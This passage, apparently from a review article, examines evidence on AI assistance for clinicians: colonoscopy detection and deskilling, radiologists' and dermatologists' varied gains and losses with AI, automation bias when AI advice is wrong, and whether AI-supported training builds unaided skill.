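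Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, also questioned whether the software in the Japanese study had helped patients. Doctors without CADe had found more large adenomas and had detected invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. Henry and East suggested that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. They also challenged the use of ADR itself. A high ADR probably predicts fewer later cancers because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. Software that points out tiny adenomas already in view can raise the ADR without making the inspection more thorough. On this argument, unassisted ADR remains a fair measure of a doctor's care, but assisted ADR may not be comparable with it.

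In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team gave the underlying counts, which weaken the criticism. Doctors found 79 high-grade adenomas without CADe and 72 with it, although the reported rates were 4.6% and 3.0%. Each group had 2,356 patients, so 79 would be 3.4% of patients, and the published percentages are probably shares of all growths found. CADe adds many small growths to that total, which lowers the share of serious ones even if doctors miss none of them. The difference in cancers is harder to explain, since doctors found 31 without CADe and 16 with it. If the groups were alike, a split that uneven would happen by chance about once in 25 times.

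Okumura's team attributes the difference in cancers to unrecorded differences between the patients, because the cancers averaged about two centimetres across and a doctor would be unlikely to overlook them with or without software. This is plausible, but if sicker patients ended up in the rooms without CADe, they probably also had more adenomas, which would inflate the unassisted ADR. A constant difference between the patients would not make that rate rise over time, but a growing one could.

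### Taking the software away

Budzyń and colleagues asked for randomised crossover trials, in which some doctors would start with AI and others without it, and then swap, so that any change in season or patients would affect both groups alike. No such trial seems to have been published yet. The closest is a Norwegian study on which Mori also worked, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Its 13 doctors all followed the same sequence, examining patients before receiving CADe, then with it, then after its removal.

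Pedersen and colleagues measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) that the doctor estimated to be 5 millimetres or larger. Polyps counted whether or not a laboratory confirmed that they were adenomas. The experienced doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the inexperienced ones had done between 100 and 1,000.

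| Doctors | Before CADe | With CADe | After removal | Odds ratio, after against before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Neither group was significantly better or worse after the software was removed. The inexperienced doctors' rate was higher than at the start, but the odds ratio, which compares each doctor with their own earlier results, shows almost no change. Two doctors with high rates did 244 of that group's 476 examinations in the last phase, while three others did 25 or fewer each. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports a lasting benefit for trainees who learned with CADe. The Norwegian results neither confirm nor rule out such a benefit.

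The result for the experienced Norwegian doctors is the most relevant to the Polish finding. The Polish odds ratio of 0.69 lies outside the Norwegian range of 0.76 to 1.12, so a loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely among the Norwegian doctors. The Norwegians also had less unassisted practice between the first and last phases, which were on average nearly ten months apart, because the software was on throughout the middle phase. If three months of alternating days had caused the Polish doctors to lose a fifth of their detections, the Norwegians should have lost a similar share or more.

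The Norwegian study could still have missed a smaller effect. At the lower end of the range, the experienced doctors' rate would have dropped from 28.3% to about 23%. The measure also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, and the Polish doctors may have been missing mainly small ones. The study included no doctors who never received the software, so a general improvement in equipment or technique could have offset a loss of skill.

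A crossover trial would need to count small adenomas as well. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, it would need about 820 unassisted colonoscopies in each group, and more to allow for differences between doctors. A few busy clinics could provide that many. Finding doctors who have not already worked with AI would be harder, and will become more difficult as the software spreads.

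## Does AI assistance help all radiologists and dermatologists equally?

The colonoscopy trials compare average detection with and without software, but an average can rise while some doctors get worse. Differences between individual doctors are easier to study among radiologists, who interpret X-rays and scans, and dermatologists, who diagnose skin disease, because researchers can show hundreds of them the same images. Most of these experiments measure how well doctors perform with AI assistance. Some also plant errors in the AI's advice to see how doctors perform when it is wrong.

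### Mammograms and the older detection software

Long before modern AI, hospitals used software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms (breast X-rays). In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection*, a 2003 study, 19 radiologists read mammograms from 120 women, 31 of whom turned out to have cancer after a negative screening. With the software, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2% without it. But they also recalled healthy women for more tests in 23.9% of readings, up from 16.9%. All 19 recalled more women, and two of them found no more cancers. The software marked an average of 2.8 places per woman but only 16 of the 31 cancers, so most of its marks were false alarms.

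Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, found that software that marks possible cancers on mammograms could worsen the performance of the best readers. They reanalysed an experiment in which 50 readers had judged 180 mammograms with and without the software. With it, the 44 readers who were less good at telling cancer from healthy tissue found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, most of which the software had marked. The six best readers found 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 hardest cancers. They may have taken the absence of a mark to mean there was no cancer. But the result for the best readers rests on only 90 readings, and the researchers chose the cutoffs separating better from weaker readers after seeing the data, which may have exaggerated the loss.

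A smaller study, *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, also points to larger gains for weaker readers. Thirteen readers went from finding 63% of cancers alone to 68% with the software, while seven others went from 74% to 73%. Differences between readers in the same group were much larger than either change. The older software seems to have achieved little in everyday use. According to *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 study of 271 American radiologists and more than 300,000 patients found no benefit.

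### Gains and losses among 140 radiologists

Modern AI is more accurate, so the older results do not settle the question. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024), Yu, Moehring and colleagues studied 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients and estimated the probability of each of 15 findings, such as a broken rib or fluid around the lungs. Among them, 107 read 30 cases with the AI's probabilities on screen and 30 different cases without them, while the other 33 read the same 60 cases both ways. Yu and colleagues measured error as the gap, on a scale of 0 to 100, between a radiologist's probability and the average from a panel of experts.

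Working alone, each radiologist had an average error of between about 6 and 14 points. With the AI, some improved by as much as 1.4 points and others got worse by as much as 1.3. Chance makes people look more different than they are, so Yu and colleagues adjusted the results for it. After the adjustment, the half of the radiologists who responded better to the AI improved by 0.47 points, and the other half got worse by 0.36. The average effect was therefore close to zero, even though the AI helped some radiologists and hurt others.

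Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not significantly predict which radiologists would benefit from AI assistance, either alone or together. They recommended that hospitals test each radiologist's response to a tool on realistic cases before deciding whether to provide it.

The accuracy of the AI's advice mattered much more. Radiologists' error fell by about 0.7 points on average when the AI's probability was within 20 points of the panel's, but rose by almost 17 points when it was more than 80 points off. Mistakes that large were rare (371 readings, compared with about 176,000 in the most accurate category), so they barely affect the average. Radiologists also did worse when the AI overestimated the probability of a finding than when it underestimated it by the same amount.

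### Why the weakest readers seem to gain most

Regression to the mean, the statistical effect that may have lowered detection at one of the Polish clinics, can make AI appear to help weak readers most even when it does nothing. In Yu and colleagues' data, a radiologist appeared to gain about 0.36 points more from the AI for each extra point of error when working alone. This seemed at first to confirm the common assumption that weak readers benefit most because they have the most room to improve.

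Suppose 100 radiologists each have an 80% chance of reading any X-ray correctly. Each reads 100 X-rays alone, then another 100 with an AI tool that has no effect on their accuracy. Luck will typically move a score about four points either way, so on the first set the lower-scoring half will average about 77 and the upper half about 83. Because those differences were due to luck, both halves will average about 80 on the second set. The tool will seem to have helped the "weak" readers by three points and hurt the "strong" ones by three.

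The remedy is to rank readers on one set of cases and measure their improvement on another, so that luck on the first set doesn't affect the second. When Yu and colleagues did this, unassisted skill no longer significantly predicted who improved. The better radiologists were still better with AI, so it did not even out the differences between them.

Many studies lack this safeguard. In *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model*, one radiologist improved significantly with AI and another, who had started with a higher score, did not. The researchers suggested a "ceiling effect", meaning that good readers have little left to gain. That may be right, but the first radiologist could also have had an unlucky first session, and two readers are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

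The question is still open. Martin (2026, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*) reanalysed data on all 227 radiologists in the experiment from which Yu and colleagues took their 140. He counted a reading as accurate if it fell on the same side of 50% as the expert panel's. Average accuracy rose only from 90.09% to 90.61% with the AI. He measured each radiologist's skill on cases other than the one used to measure improvement, and found that less accurate radiologists gained slightly more, though this could have been chance (p = 0.052).

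The result became clearer when Martin also considered how well the radiologists judged their own accuracy. Someone who is 90% confident on average and right 90% of the time judges it well. Among radiologists who judged themselves about equally well, those whose accuracy was one standard deviation lower (a typical difference between radiologists) gained about 0.7 percentage points more from the AI. Among equally accurate radiologists, those who judged themselves one standard deviation better gained about 0.5 points more. This makes sense, because radiologists who know when they are likely to be wrong also know when to take advice. But both effects are small, and neither was statistically significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists that approximates Yu's. Martin had also co-written the earlier experiment that suggested the idea.

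Reviews published in 2026 also give little support to the idea that AI will make junior doctors as good as senior ones. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, which pools earlier studies, found that junior doctors using AI still did worse than senior doctors using it, after adjusting for the type of scan. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, which covers three-dimensional mammography, reports no significant improvement from AI for either junior or senior radiologists.

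### How radiologists weigh the AI's opinion

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, who ran the chest X-ray experiment, examined why such accurate software helped so little. They concentrated on two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities around the heart. On these, the AI agreed with the expert panel better than 78% of the 227 radiologists did, so most of them would have scored higher by copying it. The radiologists did use its advice, moving their probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they came no closer to the panel's verdict. Giving them the patient's clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced their error by 4%.

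Gains on some cases cancelled out losses on others. The AI improved accuracy when it gave a finding a very low probability, and reduced accuracy when it gave a middling one. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that a finding was absent. Overall, 48% of the radiologists improved.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine two opinions. It works with the odds that a finding is present:

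log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(reader's own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output is when the finding is present than when it is absent. A perfect reasoner would set the weights *b* and *d* to 1 and count only what the AI adds to what she already knows. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that radiologists gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and themselves a weight of 0.88, so they gave the AI far too little weight.

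Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a finding (odds of 1 to 4), and the AI gives an output that is four times as likely if the finding is present as if it is absent. If the output is entirely new evidence to her, her estimate should rise to 50% (odds of 1 to 1). With the estimated weights, it rises to about 30%.

Giving the AI too little weight would only reduce its benefit, but the radiologists also made a mistake that could do harm. They treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. If the AI is responding to a faint shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account, its output gives her no new information. She should keep her estimate at 20%, but she raises it to about 30%. This explains how doctors can trust a machine too little on average and still follow it in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues use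 "automation bias" only for giving the AI more weight than one's own judgment, and they found the reverse. In the wider sense of following wrong advice, automation bias can still occur.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should usually give a case either to the AI or to an unaided radiologist, and only rarely to a radiologist who sees the AI's opinion, unless training can correct these mistakes. The radiologists had seen only 50 practice examples, and the AI gave only probabilities, without showing where on the image it had found something. More experience or a better display might change the result. The panel's verdict is also expert opinion, not a confirmed diagnosis, though the results held up when the researchers defined the correct answer in other ways.

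### When a reader with AI does worse than the AI

A doctor who works with AI can do better than she would alone and still do worse than the AI. With a hypothetical AI that reads 85 of 100 X-rays correctly, she will get fewer than 85 right if she rejects more of its right answers than she corrects of its wrong ones.

| Reader (invented figures) | Right alone | Right with AI, 85 cases where it is right | Right with AI, 15 cases where it is wrong | Total with AI |
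|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reader | 75 | 80 | 4 | 84 |
| Average reader who spots bad advice | 75 | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Strong reader who trusts it too much | 88 | 82 | 4 | 86 |

The average reader gains nine points from using the AI, but the AI alone would have done better, because she rejects five of its right answers and corrects only four of its wrong ones. If she corrected eight, she would do better with the AI than it does alone. The strong reader does better with the AI than it does alone, but worse than she did unaided.

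The more accurate an AI is, the harder it is for a reader checking it to improve on it. If the AI is right on a share *a* of cases, and the reader rejects a share *j* of its right answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones, she does better than the AI only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *aj*. If she rejects just 5% of its right answers, she has to correct about 28% of its mistakes to break even with an AI that is right 85% of the time, and 95% of them with one that is right 95% of the time.

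Researchers can measure *j* and *c* if doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) compares a formal theory of human-machine partnerships with seven clinical studies that recorded diagnoses in this order.

The same thing can happen outside image reading. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4, an older language model. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not examine why the model helped the doctors so little. Sánchez suggests that doctors can easily check a mark on an image, while checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation.

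### Wrong advice and missing warnings

A good AI is seldom wrong in everyday use, so researchers who want to know what doctors do with bad advice have to give it deliberately. In the best-known experiment, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) told 27 radiologists that a new AI system was suggesting how suspicious each mammogram looked on a standard scale. The researchers had actually chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The first two columns of figures below are from Sánchez, and the last applies them to the 40 test cases.

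| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong | Expected correct out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 24.7 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 25.7 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28.5 |

A radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have got 28 right. Only the very experienced group did better, and only slightly. Experience helped these radiologists resist bad advice, but even the very experienced group gave the wrong answer more than half the time when the advice was wrong.

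The fall from about 80% to 20% probably overstates the harm, because the 80% comes from cases in which the radiologists were given the right answer. Their accuracy without advice was probably in between. The advice was also wrong far more often than that of any system hospitals would use. This could make the result too pessimistic, since even a careful radiologist had many chances to be misled, or too optimistic, since radiologists who see an error only once a month may be less alert.

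*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared readings of the same brain scans with and without AI, which gives a fairer measure of harm. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, and the AI raised false alarms on some of the scans. On those scans, inexperienced readers reported nothing remarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Experience seems to have protected the very experienced readers completely, unlike in the mammogram experiment, but 30 readings per group are too few to be sure.

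An AI can also mislead a reader by giving no warning. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% alone and 39% with the AI. The readers saw the same cases both ways, so the difficulty of the cancers cannot explain the gap. The study was small and included far more AI errors than a clinic would see.

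Clinicians who have been warned or trained about AI errors still seem to be misled by them. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. In a randomised trial, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into the model's advice on three cases. These doctors reasoned less accurately than the other doctors.

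Doctors in the trial still showed automation bias after training, but because all of them had been trained, the trial cannot show whether the training helped. Untrained doctors might have done much worse. The trial is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training cannot prevent automation bias.

Bad advice may mislead doctors whether it comes from a person or an AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI or a human expert. It reduced the doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Doctors have long received bad advice from colleagues, but one program can give the same bad advice to every doctor who uses it.

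### Dermatologists and general doctors

Experiments on skin disease have found clearer benefits. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) asked 302 clinicians to choose among seven diagnoses for magnified images of pigmented spots. Their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw the AI's probability for each diagnosis. The least experienced clinicians gained most. Regression to the mean is less likely to explain this, because a doctor's years in practice do not depend on luck in the test. When the researchers supplied faulty AI advice, it misled clinicians at every level, including experts.

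*Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger online experiment with 389 dermatologists, 459 primary-care doctors and other physicians. It used 364 images of 46 skin diseases, spread almost evenly across skin tones. Doctors typed up to three diagnoses, then saw one AI suggestion, which they could add, make their first choice or ignore. The task was hard because doctors had a single photograph and did not know which diseases might appear.

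On the eight main diseases, the AI raised the accuracy of dermatologists' first choice from 27% to 36% and that of primary-care doctors from 13% to 22%. Both groups gained nine percentage points, but this was a third more right answers for the dermatologists and about two-thirds more for the primary-care doctors. Whether AI helps primary-care doctors more therefore depends on whether a researcher reports the gain in percentage points or relative to the starting accuracy. The AI alone was right 47% of the time, more often than either group with its help, but its task was easier because it chose among nine categories, while the doctors could choose from hundreds of diseases.

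Without AI, dermatologists and primary-care doctors were both about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin, counting a case as correct if any of their three diagnoses was right. The AI was about equally accurate on all skin tones, but its suggestions widened the gap for primary-care doctors by about five points and had no significant effect on the gap for dermatologists. Groh and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the AI prompts doctors to consider diseases they cannot rule out, and that primary-care doctors know less about what they can rule out on dark skin.

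Wrong suggestions did little harm in this experiment. Doctors replaced a correct first choice with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases, and the accuracy of their first choice fell by only about one percentage point when the AI was wrong. Several differences may explain why this result looks so unlike that of the mammogram experiment. The skin doctors gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and they learned the right answer after each image, so they could find out how reliable the AI was. They also had fewer correct diagnoses that a wrong suggestion could change. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

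Screen layout also affected accuracy. The button that made the AI's suggestion a doctor's first choice was at the top of the list for half of the doctors and at the bottom for the other half. With the button at the bottom, first-choice accuracy with AI was 12 points lower for dermatologists and seven points lower for primary-care doctors. These differences are about as large as the AI's average benefit, so a result from one version of a tool may not hold for another.

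### Breast screening and routine hospital use

The best evidence of benefit comes from the MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists as usual. The software sorted mammograms by risk so that one radiologist could read most of them and two could read the riskiest. According to Sánchez, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and their reading workload was 44% lower with AI support.

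Finding more cancers is useful only if those cancers matter, so the completed trial also counted cancers that came to light between screening rounds. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. Chance could explain the difference, but the result shows that AI support did not let noticeably more cancers through. False alarms were equally common in the two groups. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

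MASAI tested a whole screening workflow, so its results do not show which radiologists benefited. Some of the gain may have come from sending the riskiest mammograms to two readers rather than from better reading by individual radiologists. The trial measured only assisted performance.

In routine hospital use, radiologists can differ widely in how much they trust the same AI tool. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. The overall rejection rate fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year. Patient mortality did not change.

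Radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, which would correct the tendency to undervalue the AI that Agarwal and colleagues found. They may also have become complacent and stopped checking, as pilots do with reliable automation. Agreement rates cannot distinguish these explanations. Researchers would need to know which of the flagged clots were real, and whether the radiologists who accept almost every flag still find the clots the AI misses.

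## Can AI feedback make clinicians better when the AI is switched off?

An AI that marks a fracture on an X-ray might also teach a trainee what fractures look like. If it does, she should afterwards be better at reading X-rays on her own. Few medical studies have tested this against a comparison group, and some that seem to be about learning measured only how well people performed with the AI's help.

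### Residents who scored X-rays with AI

Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, studied eight radiology residents, doctors training to become radiologists. The residents judged how badly COVID-19 had damaged patients' lungs by scoring each of six lung regions from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 18 per patient. Each resident scored 50 chest X-rays without AI, 50 with the AI's scores available at a click, and 50 with the AI's scores always on screen.

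The more AI support the residents had, the closer they came to an expert panel's verdict. They also agreed more with each other, scoring 0.67 alone, 0.79 with AI on request and 0.81 with AI always on screen, where 1 means perfect agreement. When the AI was available on request, they consulted it on 70% of the X-rays.

Savardi and colleagues concluded that the AI was useful as a training aid. But they did not test the residents without it afterwards, so the study shows only that the AI helped while it was available.

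The study is more informative about what happens when the AI is wrong. Five experts had agreed that an error of up to 2 points in the total score was acceptable. When the AI was off by more than 3 points, the residents were off by an average of 2.88 points with AI on request and 2.75 with AI always on screen. Savardi and colleagues call this resilience, because the residents' errors stopped growing as the AI's errors got larger, but the residents' average error still exceeded the experts' limit. X-rays that an AI scores badly may also be hard for people, and the residents did not score the same X-rays without AI, so we cannot tell how far the AI misled them.

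Other studies of trainees also report large gains with the AI on. In *AI-Assisted X-ray Fracture Detection in Residency Training*, residents found 77% of fractures with AI and 58% without it. Cottingham's news article *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (2026) presents the Polish colonoscopy study as seeming to contradict a report that radiology residents who used AI made fewer errors. The two findings need not conflict if the residents were using AI when their errors were measured, because the decline in the Polish study was in unassisted performance.

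### Two trials that tested students without the AI

Two randomised trials did test learning. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence-based education assists medical students’ interpretation of hip fracture*, trained medical students in Taiwan with an AI that highlighted suspected fractures on pelvic X-rays. Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*, trained dental students in Saudi Arabia with an AI that marked suspected tooth decay in colour. The students had to judge how deep the decay went.

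| | Hip fractures | Tooth decay |
|---|---|---|
| Students who finished | 30 | 79 |
| Training with AI | 100 X-rays with suspected fractures highlighted | One-hour class on 20 X-rays, each shown with and without the AI's marks |
| Comparison group | No training session | The same class and X-rays without the marks |
| Delay before the test with AI off | One week | One day |
| AI group, before and after | 75.7% to 84.9% | 30.0 to 27.7 out of 60 |
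| Comparison group, before and after | 75.9% to 78.7% | 28.8 to 27.4 out of 60 |

In the hip-fracture study, students who trained with AI improved by 9.2 percentage points, against 2.8 in the comparison group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.042). The two groups' final scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.141). These results are compatible because the groups started level, and comparing each student's improvement removes much of the variation between strong and weak students, which makes a difference between the groups easier to detect.

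The students also scored 88.9% while using the AI, 13.1 points above their starting score. Only about half of that gain can be attributed to learning from the AI session, because some of it disappeared when the AI was switched off and the comparison group improved a little just by taking the test twice.

It is less clear that the AI caused the learning. The AI group read 300 X-rays over the trial, while the comparison group read 200 and had no practice session in between. The trial therefore shows only that practising with AI is better than not practising. Reading the extra 100 X-rays with a teacher or an answer sheet might have worked as well.

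Alkattan and colleagues ran a fairer comparison, because both groups had the same lesson from the same teacher, and found no benefit. The change in the AI group's score was 0.9 marks worse than the change in the comparison group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.0 marks worse to 3.2 marks better. A gain of more than about 5% of the available marks is therefore unlikely. But neither group did better after the class than before it, so an hour of teaching may have been too little for any method to make a difference. The students had also already completed their radiology courses.

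Alkattan and colleagues nonetheless credit the AI with making students more efficient, which their figures do not support. The AI group finished the final test in 12.8 minutes on average and the comparison group in 15.8, but the AI group was already faster before the training (17.2 minutes against 19.8), and both groups sped up by about four minutes. The figures do not support the claim that the AI kept errors down either. The average error rose by 0.09 points in the AI group and 0.12 in the comparison group on a five-point scale. Only the comparison group's rise was statistically significant, but the two rises did not differ significantly from each other.

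### Other trials, and why they disagree

The amount of practice may explain some of the disagreement. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a review, contrasts Cheng's hip-fracture trial with one by Dao and others, who found no significant difference between students who learned to read chest X-rays with AI and students who learned without it. Dao's students practised on 15 cases and Cheng's on 100. The chest X-ray software was also less accurate, because it checked for many findings at once, while the hip software gave a single yes-or-no result.

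Students' prior knowledge may also matter. Alkattan and colleagues compare their result with two earlier dental trials. Ayan and others found that students with no earlier training in dental radiology detected decay more accurately if they had trained with AI. Schropp and others found no such difference among students who already had clinical experience. But Ayan's trial may not be a test of learning, because Alkattan and colleagues also list it among studies that measured students with AI assistance available.

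In the hip-fracture trial, the students with the lowest starting scores improved most with the AI (the correlation between starting score and improvement was −0.83). Regression to the mean can create this pattern, as it did among the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment. But it should also have created the pattern in the comparison group, where the correlation was −0.02. So the AI may have helped the weaker students more, although each group had only 15 students.

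The most favourable comparison of AI with human teaching comes from ultrasound. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Lyu and others in which 12 residents learned to classify breast lumps. Residents who learned with detection software scored 52 out of 100 on average, those taught by an expert scored 54, and those who studied alone scored 38. Li and colleagues conclude that software can be nearly as effective as expert teaching. But with about four residents per group, the trial could easily have missed a real advantage for the teacher.

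A larger trial by Chen and others ran for 18 months in several hospitals. Residents who had AI-assisted or specialist training diagnosed thyroid lumps more accurately than residents who had conventional training. These two ultrasound trials are evidence of learning only if the residents took the final test with the software off, and Li and colleagues' summary doesn't make clear whether they did.

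Some trials are too small to be evidence either way. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence and Traditional Learning Tools for Chest X‐Ray Interpretation*, five students who used an AI tool had a median score of 13 out of 25, and five who used an online reference library had a median of 15.

### Teaching people what the AI has noticed

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, who ran the skin-cancer experiment with 302 clinicians, also tried using what their AI had learned to teach medical students, without having the students use the AI. They found that when the program identified pigmented actinic keratoses, which are growths caused by sun exposure, it relied heavily on the skin around the spot, where sun damage is often visible. They taught the students to look for this damage, and the students then recognised the condition more often.

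This is the clearest case of an AI adding to what people can do unaided, because the students learned a rule that they could apply without the AI and that a human teacher could pass on to the next class. However, the experiment covered only one cue for one diagnosis, and the method works only when researchers can turn what the program uses into something people can see and describe.

### Answering first or commenting afterwards

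AI can give a trainee its answer immediately, or comment on hers after she has committed to it. The order could matter a great deal for learning. If she decides that a hip is normal and the AI then highlights a crack, she finds out that she missed it and can look again. If the AI highlights the crack from the start, she may agree without ever learning that she would have missed it.

Most of the medical trials tested the first arrangement. Cheng's students saw the highlighted image together with the original, and because the software left normal hips unmarked, they could also infer the answer from a missing highlight. Alkattan's students saw the marked and unmarked versions side by side. Savardi's residents could form their own opinion before they clicked the button, but they didn't have to. They said that in everyday practice they would prefer to see the AI's scores after forming their own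 view.

None of these trials randomly assigned learners to an AI that answers first or one that comments afterwards. The closest is the high school mathematics experiment, in which only the tool that gave away answers did harm. The tutor that withheld answers gave help during the problem, so the experiment did not test feedback after the student had answered. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) proposes experiments that vary whether the AI supplies answers, hints, feedback or evaluation, and then test people without the AI.

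Outside medicine, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people online for three randomised experiments. People practised fractions or reading comprehension for a few minutes, with or without an AI that had the solutions, then answered three more questions unaided. In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of the final questions and the others 74%, but the way Liu and colleagues excluded weak participants probably exaggerated the gap. After they fixed this in the second experiment, the figures were 71% and 77%. In the third, on reading comprehension, they were 76% and 89%. People who had used the AI also skipped more questions, significantly so in the first and third experiments, so part of the gap may reflect less effort instead of less ability. Participants' pay did not depend on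 their answers, which gave them little reason to persist. In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so this may reflect differences between the people who made each choice. In a smaller 2026 trial for the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, and those who had an AI assistant scored lower on a quiz afterwards.

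### Never-skilling: the argument and the evidence

The argument that AI can cause never-skilling is that trainees build judgment by making a first attempt, which AI can take away. BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026) uses the example of chest pain. In a study of more than 42 million visits to American emergency departments for chest pain, doctors diagnosed a heart attack or a closely related condition in only 5.1%, and more than half had causes unrelated to the heart. A doctor has to think of several possible causes before she can rule any out. If AI always produces the first list, a trainee practises comparing lists and may never learn to make one.

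Cottingham describes how Nan Liu, a medical AI researcher at Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore, and his team divide the problem into three processes. Trainees may not develop clinical reasoning because the AI supplies the answers. They may not learn when to trust the AI and when to check it. They may also lose the habit of monitoring their own thinking and recognising when they are unsure. The second would matter even if the AI never broke down, because trainees who cannot judge its answers cannot catch its mistakes. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* applies the same reasoning to ultrasound, where trainees who learn anatomy and measurement only with AI may never acquire the skill to recognise when it is wrong.

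In *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, Monnerat calls never-skilling a risk model and a research agenda, and notes that direct causal evidence in clinical trainees is lacking. Surveys show only that students use AI widely. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* reports an Austrian survey of 438 students in which 80% had used AI for their studies or assignments, but cautions that such surveys are not direct evidence of dependence or impaired reasoning.

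The trials that tested students with the AI off have not found never-skilling either. Cheng's students improved after training with AI, and Alkattan's did about as well as the comparison group. This is reassuring about short lessons, but never-skilling would come from years in which a trainee seldom works alone. The students in these trials used AI for only an hour or for one set of X-rays, between long periods of ordinary teaching.

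A trainee can improve while using AI and still end up less skilled than she would have been without it. Suppose a resident finds 50% of tumours at the start of her training and 70% after two years with AI. If she would have reached 80% without the AI, it has held her back. The results for the colonoscopy trainees and the less experienced Norwegian doctors discussed earlier therefore cannot show whether AI helped or hindered their learning unless they are compared with similar doctors who learned over the same period without the software. The same kind of comparison is needed to judge how training mainly on a robot affects surgical residents' skill at open surgery.

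Educators disagree about what to do in the meantime. Nan Liu and his team would have students show that they can reason independently before they use AI as a clinical tool, then practise finding and correcting its errors, and only later learn to work with it. Laurah Turner, who leads work on AI in education at the University of Cincinnati's medical college, uses AI exercises from the first year onwards. She told Cottingham that AI appears to erode skills when it replaces mental effort and may build them when it demands effort, but she called the evidence so far "sparks of signal".

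The hip-fracture result gives some support to starting early, since the weakest students gained most. But those students used the AI for a lesson and then had to take a test alone. Liu's team is mainly concerned with a different use, treating patients with AI from the first day.

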